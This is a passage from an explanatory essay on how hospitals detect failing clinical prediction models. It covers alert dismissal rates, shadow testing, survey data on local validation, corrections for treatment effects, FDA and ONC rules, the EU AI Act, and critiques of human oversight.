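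The freedom to act is the easiest of these conditions for a hospital to create, because it can change its own rules. Hart refused an order and a doctor backed him, but other nurses told their union that they could not override an algorithm. A doctor in a nursing facility cannot make an insurer pay. Unlimited freedom has a drawback, though, because clinicians also dismiss true alerts. A hospital could let a nurse depart from a protocol if she calls a doctor and records her reason. People who can see the patient would still make the decision, and the hospital could learn from the records.

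### How scattered doubts become a finding

A clinician's doubt can be useful even if it is unreliable, as long as it prompts a test that can show whether the model is faulty. The fifth premise is therefore less demanding than the others in one respect, because even a nurse who is usually wrong about models can help if someone checks her reports.

Such reports can lead to action. Michigan's hospital paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained. But Karandeep Singh's curiosity about secretive vendors seems to have prompted the 2021 audit, rather than a complaint from ward staff. The audit's finding is the best known about a clinical model, but it is therefore poor evidence that clinicians' doubts normally lead to a model being tested.

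People who receive warnings about a model can also fail to pass them on. IBM kept its own specialists' warnings about Watson inside the company for about a year. Hospitals don't automatically learn of problems found at other hospitals, either. Pew Charitable Trusts noted in its account of the Michigan audit that no formal system monitored the sepsis model across hospitals, and that nobody was required to file a central report when faulty AI deprived a patient of proper care.

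Software can record every dismissed alert, so hospitals can collect some of their staff's doubts without waiting for complaints. If staff dismiss 75% of false alerts and 29% of true ones, as at Johns Hopkins, and 27% of alerts are true, they will dismiss about 62% of all alerts. If the model deteriorated until only 12% were true, as in the Michigan audit, and staff sorted them as well as before, they would dismiss about 69%.

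On a ward with 50 alerts a month, chance alone would typically move the monthly figure by about seven points, so nobody could distinguish a real rise of seven points from chance. Across a hospital with 1,000 alerts a month, chance would seldom move the figure by more than three points, so the same rise would stand out. By pooling its clinicians' judgements, the hospital can therefore detect a change that no individual clinician could.

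Clinicians may dismiss more alerts because the model has got worse, because they are busier, or because they have learned from colleagues to click the alert away. Hospitals can better distinguish these explanations if clinicians record a specific reason for each dismissal, which a menu offering only "not relevant" would prevent. If clinicians gave "already on antibiotics" as the reason for 40 of 100 dismissals (an invented figure), the hospital would have good evidence that the alert was arriving after doctors had begun treatment, which was one of the main faults of Epic's first version.

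WISeR, a Medicare pilot in six states, uses AI to help decide requests for advance approval of care. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), the AI in Texas approved 62% of requests, and human clinical review raised the share to 84%. Reviewers therefore approved about 58% of the requests that the AI had not. The outcome depended heavily on the reviewers, but the AI was not necessarily wrong about these requests, since a system might be designed to pass every doubtful request to a person. The public learned the figures only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records.

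The number of alerts is even easier to track, because a hospital can count them without knowing anyone's diagnosis. A sudden change in the number, like the April 2020 surge, is a reason to investigate, but it does not show whether the model has become less accurate. A hospital cannot identify the patients a model misses from alert counts or dismissals, so somebody has to check the unflagged patients as well.

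### What a governance committee can add

Many hospitals assign the review of AI systems to a governance committee. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, in the *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”*, recommend that its members understand both the AI system and how clinicians will use it. They also recommend that the committee check models periodically with the developer's help, and that frontline staff have a way to report suspected problems to the committee.

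Some of the most useful warnings would come from the IT department, whose staff never see patients. Finlayson and colleagues describe a model for predicting deaths in intensive care that suddenly became less accurate when the hospital's new data software recorded the same measurements slightly differently. When American insurers and hospitals adopted a new set of diagnosis codes, the recorded frequency of one in six diagnostic categories rose or fell by over 20% almost at once. A doctor would have little chance of connecting a strange prediction with either event, but the IT department knows the date of every such change. The committee can ask for advance notice and check the model's inputs before the switch. Clinicians can then report the changes that the IT department misses.

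A committee's independence also matters. If its members chose the model and promised savings from it, they may not welcome evidence that it fails. This is a reason to publish the results or ask outsiders to check them.

### Testing a model before clinicians see it

A hospital can test a model before launch so that clinicians' doubts are not its first evidence of a problem. In local validation, analysts apply the model to the hospital's own past patients and compare its scores with their outcomes. Accuracy can drop sharply when a model is used at a new hospital. Finlayson and colleagues cite a model of rheumatoid arthritis outcomes whose AUC was 0.91 at the university hospital that supplied its data and 0.74 at a public hospital.

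Testing a model on past records can make it look better than it will be in use, because those records contain information that staff entered late. The editorial *Translating machine learning innovations into clinical practice* warns that a retrospective test also cannot show whether the data a model needs will be available at the bedside. It adds that few of the articles it introduces deal with later stages such as shadow testing.

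In shadow testing, or silent running, a hospital runs the model on current patients but hides the scores from clinicians so that they cannot influence treatment. The model receives the same incomplete and delayed data it would receive after launch. Analysts wait for the diagnoses, then calculate sensitivity and positive predictive value at several thresholds. They can also count how many alerts a day each threshold would have produced. Mass General Brigham and Tufts both tested the second version of Epic's model this way.

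Such a test can expose a very poor model quickly. At the rates in the 2021 audit, Michigan admitted about 50 septic patients a week. A model with 80% sensitivity should flag about 40 of them, but Epic's first version, at Michigan's threshold, would have flagged about 17. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Smaller faults take much longer to find. A hospital needs around 370 patients with the condition to measure a sensitivity of about 60% to within five percentage points. If 3.3% of patients have sepsis, as in the four-system test of version 2, it would need about 11,000 patients in total to include that many cases. A hospital with 3,000 admissions a year would take almost four years to reach that number, and by then its patients or the model would probably have changed. Small hospitals would have to pool their data with others or rely on tests done elsewhere.

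Silent running also cannot show whether staff will respond sensibly to the alerts or whether patients will benefit. The kidney-injury alert described earlier was accurate but unhelpful, and it would easily have passed a silent test.

### How many American hospitals test their models

The main evidence comes from a yearly survey by the American Hospital Association. Nong and colleagues (2025) analyzed the 2023 responses from 2,425 hospitals and found that about 65% used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested the models for accuracy on data from their own health system, and 44% had tested them locally for bias, meaning worse performance for some groups of patients.

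*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), a newer analysis by federal officials, includes the 2024 survey and shows that hospitals' use of predictive AI rose from 66% to 71%. The table shows what hospitals with predictive models reported about testing them.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Tested at least some models for accuracy | 80% | 82% |
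| Tested all or most models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| Tested at least some models for bias | 73% | 74% |
| Tested all or most models for bias | 44% | 57% |
| Monitored at least some models after launch | not asked | 79% |
| Monitored all or most models after launch | not asked | 58% |

Both analyses use the same 2023 survey, but Nong and colleagues report that 61% of hospitals tested models for accuracy, while the other analysis reports 80%. Nong and colleagues probably excluded hospitals that tested only a few of their models, because their figures are close to the other analysis's 2023 figures for hospitals that tested all or most of them.

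These numbers are probably optimistic. Only about half of the hospitals responded in 2024, and although the researchers weighted the results to account for this, hospitals with something to report may have been more likely to respond. The survey also did not assess how good the tests were. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, states that most clinical AI tools in use are never systematically re-evaluated. This is consistent with the survey if many hospitals count an occasional look at a vendor's dashboard as monitoring.

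The survey went to the person at each hospital who knew most about its information technology, yet 18% of respondents did not know whether their hospital monitored its models after launch. This is also worrying, because a nurse who doubts a model at such a hospital may well have nobody to tell.

In 2024, 66% of hospitals with predictive models had a committee or task force responsible for evaluating them, and 60% gave responsibility to department heads. Only 41% named IT staff, who are often the first to know that a model's inputs will change. Three quarters made several groups responsible, which can bring in more expertise but can also let each group assume that another is doing the work.

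Testing was more common in hospitals that built their own models, belonged to a larger system or had high profit margins. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* lists possible reasons Nong's team considered for skipping tests, including cost, a lack of technical skill and the belief that testing isn't required. Most hospitals buy models from the company that supplies their record software and may assume that it has tested them enough, but the Michigan audit gave them reason to doubt that.

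### Why testing gets harder after launch

A model can look worse because treatment has prevented the events it predicted, as in the earlier example of the heart-attack drug. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) examines how large this distortion can be and how hospitals might correct it.

In a variant of the earlier worked example, the condition is a future event that treatment can sometimes prevent, such as a cardiac arrest. Without treatment, 50 of 1,000 patients would have the event. The model flags 40 of them, along with 190 patients who would not have it. Staff treat everyone it flags and prevent 20 of the 40 events.

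| | If nobody acted on the alerts | After staff acted on them |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who have the event | 40 | 20 |
| Unflagged patients who have the event | 10 | 10 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 67% |
| Positive predictive value | 17% | 9% |
| Negative predictive value | 99% | 99% |

The model predicts risk as well as before, and treating the patients it flagged has prevented the event in 20 of them, but its positive predictive value has halved. If the treatment always worked, no flagged patient would have the event, and the measured sensitivity would be zero. A committee that did not understand that successful treatment lowers these measures might switch off a useful model.

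In a simulation by Ansari and colleagues, when the model's alerts led staff to treat an extra 16% of patients, the recorded sensitivity was about 40% too low and the positive predictive value about 65% too low, in relative terms. The negative predictive value did not change, because it depends only on patients without an alert.

Sepsis alerts can distort accuracy figures in the opposite direction, because they prompt the cultures and antibiotics that make a patient count as septic. A committee must therefore work out how its alerts affect the recorded outcome before it can interpret a rise or fall in accuracy.

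The most reliable remedy is to hide the model's output for some patients, chosen at random, and measure accuracy among them. The Copenhagen trial of the cardiac-arrest detector hid alerts in this way. Ansari and colleagues object that hiding output becomes ethically difficult once clinicians depend on a tool. The objection is strong if the tool still works, but the hospital may not know whether it does, and then it is less clear which group of patients is being put at risk. Hiding scores for a small share of patients for a short period would limit the possible harm, but it would yield few cases of a rare condition.

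Monitoring patients' outcomes instead can mislead a hospital. Outcomes can fail to improve because staff ignore a good model or have no effective treatment, and they can improve because of the season. Ansari and colleagues warn that adding the clinicians' response to the model as a predictor can make the discrepancy worse. Treated patients are usually sicker, so the model associates treatment with high risk and raises its estimates for people whom treatment has just protected.

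Their own method estimates what would have happened if the model had not existed:

corrected positive predictive value = recorded positive predictive value − (change in event rate caused by the model / share of patients flagged)

In the example, the recorded value is 20 out of 230, or 8.7%. The model reduced the event rate by two percentage points, from 5% to 3%, and flagged 23% of patients. Dividing the two-point reduction by 23% gives 8.7 points, and adding these to the recorded value restores the original 17%.

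The two percentage points are hard to estimate. The hospital has to know how much the treatment reduces risk and how many more patients received it because of the model. If sicker patients are more likely to be treated for reasons missing from the records, the estimate will be wrong, and no test can rule this out. The correction worked well in simulations, where the researchers knew the true effects. It applies only to models that make one prediction per patient, so a hospital could not use it directly on Epic's second version, which keeps updating each patient's score.

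Slow outcomes also make models harder to check. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests watching an earlier outcome as a warning, such as five-day survival for a model that predicts 30-day survival. This would help less with a ten-year heart-risk score. Even a good result does not last. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* argues that every model has an expiry date, which is usually unstated.

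### The American exemption for software that clinicians can check

American law relies on clinicians' ability to review software. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support programs from regulation as medical devices. To qualify, a program must work with ordinary medical information, must not analyse medical images or certain signals, such as heart tracings, and must offer recommendations to a health professional. It must also be intended to let that professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

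The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets these conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that is not legally binding and that replaced a version from earlier the same month. To make review possible, FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language the intended patients, the inputs and the data used to develop the software, and report the results of validation studies. The software should also alert the clinician to missing or unexpected patient data. By this standard, IBM should have told oncologists that Watson's training relied on synthetic cases.

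The FDA excludes software for urgent decisions from the exemption because clinicians are unlikely to have time to review it. The agency adds that automation bias increases under time pressure, citing a 2004 conference paper. A sepsis alert that requires a rapid response would therefore normally count as a device, as would software that monitors emergency calls.

The time available for review is a reasonable criterion, but it does not show whether the review would reveal an error. FDA says it does not intend to enforce device rules against a program that estimates the risk of future cardiovascular events from facts such as weight, smoking and blood pressure. It would still regulate the same program if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours. But more time would have helped little with the faulty British heart-risk scores, because most of them looked normal.

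The exemption also depends on what the developer intends clinicians to be able to do, not on how well they do it. FDA says some developers may need to test whether users can understand the information, but it does not ask for evidence that those users reject wrong recommendations. The doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study could read CORA's sources, but they often gave up a right answer when a source seemed to support a wrong one.

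### The repeal of disclosure rules

Since January 2025, a separate set of rules has required vendors of certified record software to give hospitals 31 facts about each predictive tool they supply, including who funded it, which data its developers used, how they validated it and how they would monitor it. Officials call this information a "model card". The rules also required developers to manage the tools' risks.

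The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, has repealed both requirements. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) appeared on 28 October 2026 and takes effect 60 days later, on 28 December according to Nonalgorithmic. The old requirements therefore still apply in early December 2026.

ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients, that the work of producing them discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination in health care. It is probably right about clinicians, since a description of the training data is of little use to a doctor during treatment.

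Most people who commented on the proposal opposed the removal, and some answered that the cards were meant for hospital purchasing, safety and governance teams. This is the stronger argument, because a committee cannot easily plan a local test without knowing which patients, label and threshold the vendor used, and it needs the vendor's figures to notice that its own are worse. ONC's evidence that bedside clinicians ignored the cards is a good reason not to rely on those clinicians to detect a bad model, but it does not justify taking the information away from the people who could test it.

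Hospitals can still demand the same facts in their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends. A large system may succeed, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power with the company that supplies its entire record system and is less likely to be able to test the model itself. Some vendors still have a reason to disclose, because FDA's guidance recommends providing similar information for software that claims the exemption.

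### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, and disregard or reverse it. High-risk systems include AI in medical devices that an independent body must assess before sale.

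Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A nurse in Melissa Beebe's position would have firmer grounds to ask who may overrule an alert. But no law can ensure that reviewers see a hidden error, and knowing about automation bias may not prevent it. Flawed advice seems to have misled the doctors in the Pakistani trial even though they had been trained to evaluate AI critically.

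In addition to human oversight, the Act requires developers to monitor high-risk systems after sale and organisations that use them to report serious incidents. These duties could help hospitals learn of each other's doubts about a system, which American rules do little to ensure.

As passed, the Act would apply these requirements to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 August 2028 at the latest. Either way, Article 14 does not yet bind medical device makers in December 2026, so there is no experience of how well it protects patients.

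### Critics of human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies assign to them. He also argued that the policies can do harm, because officials who can point to a human reviewer can more easily adopt a faulty algorithm and avoid responsibility for it.

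Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that the algorithm suits the task, give evidence that the proposed oversight works, and let the public examine both. He wrote about government, but the American exemption for clinical software has the weakness he describes, because it requires an opportunity for review but no evidence that review works.

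Under his proposal, a hospital would have to measure how many of a model's errors its staff correct and how many correct outputs they wrongly override. Johns Hopkins collected such figures for TREWS, so this is possible, but it did so while clinicians were already using the system, and few hospitals could match the effort. Strictly requiring proof before launch might keep useful models out of smaller hospitals. Requiring hospitals to begin with a limited trial and publish the results would reduce that risk.

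The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish is more concerned with who takes the blame when an automated system fails. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that a person working with the system can protect the technology and its makers by absorbing the blame, as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Public accounts of both emphasised the operators' mistakes, although the design of the systems had helped to cause them.

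By Beebe's account, which UC Davis disputes, she feared discipline if she overrode the sepsis alert and was wrong. If a nurse in that position obeyed a harmful recommendation, the vendor could still say that its software only advised her.

Some responsibility is useful, because people who answer for a decision have a reason to check it. But it cannot help a clinician notice an error that cannot be seen in a single case. Blame may also weaken the reporting a hospital depends on. A radiologist who missed a cancer after accepting the software's mistake has a strong reason to keep quiet, but also has the best evidence of how the software misleads people.

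### The case for professional discretion

Other researchers have gained more respect for clinicians' judgement by watching them work with AI. In *Repairing Innovation* (2020), Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins studied Sepsis Watch, a prediction system at Duke University's hospital. Nurses monitored the system's risk scores and telephoned emergency doctors about patients who might have sepsis. They learned when to call a busy doctor, how to present a score that the doctor might resent, and what to check in the chart before calling. Elish and Watkins argue that this work, which the system's designers had largely taken for granted, was essential to making the system useful. Requiring nurses to pass on every alert would have removed much of this work.

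Sarah Lebovitz, Hila Lifshitz-Assaf and Natalia Levina observed radiologists in three departments of a large American hospital for *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (2022). In all three, the AI often disagreed with the radiologists without giving reasons, which made the radiologists less certain. Only one department regularly used the AI's results in its final judgements. Its radiologists looked into the disagreements and tried to work out how the AI's results related to what they could see. Radiologists in the other two departments did not do this and in practice left the results out of their decisions.

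These studies describe well how review can work and, unlike accuracy figures, show what clinicians do between seeing an output and making a decision. They do not measure whether patients did better or how many of the AI's errors the careful department caught. They suggest that good review takes time and effort, which an expert's presence does not guarantee.

*Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (2021), by the same three researchers, follows managers who were evaluating five AI tools for a hospital. The tools had high reported accuracy, but the hospital's experts were disappointed when they tried them. The managers then examined how the developers had labelled the training data and found that the labels left out much of what experts do to reach a sound judgement in practice. The managers had the time and authority to investigate the experts' dissatisfaction, and they did so before the hospital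 had come to depend on the tools.
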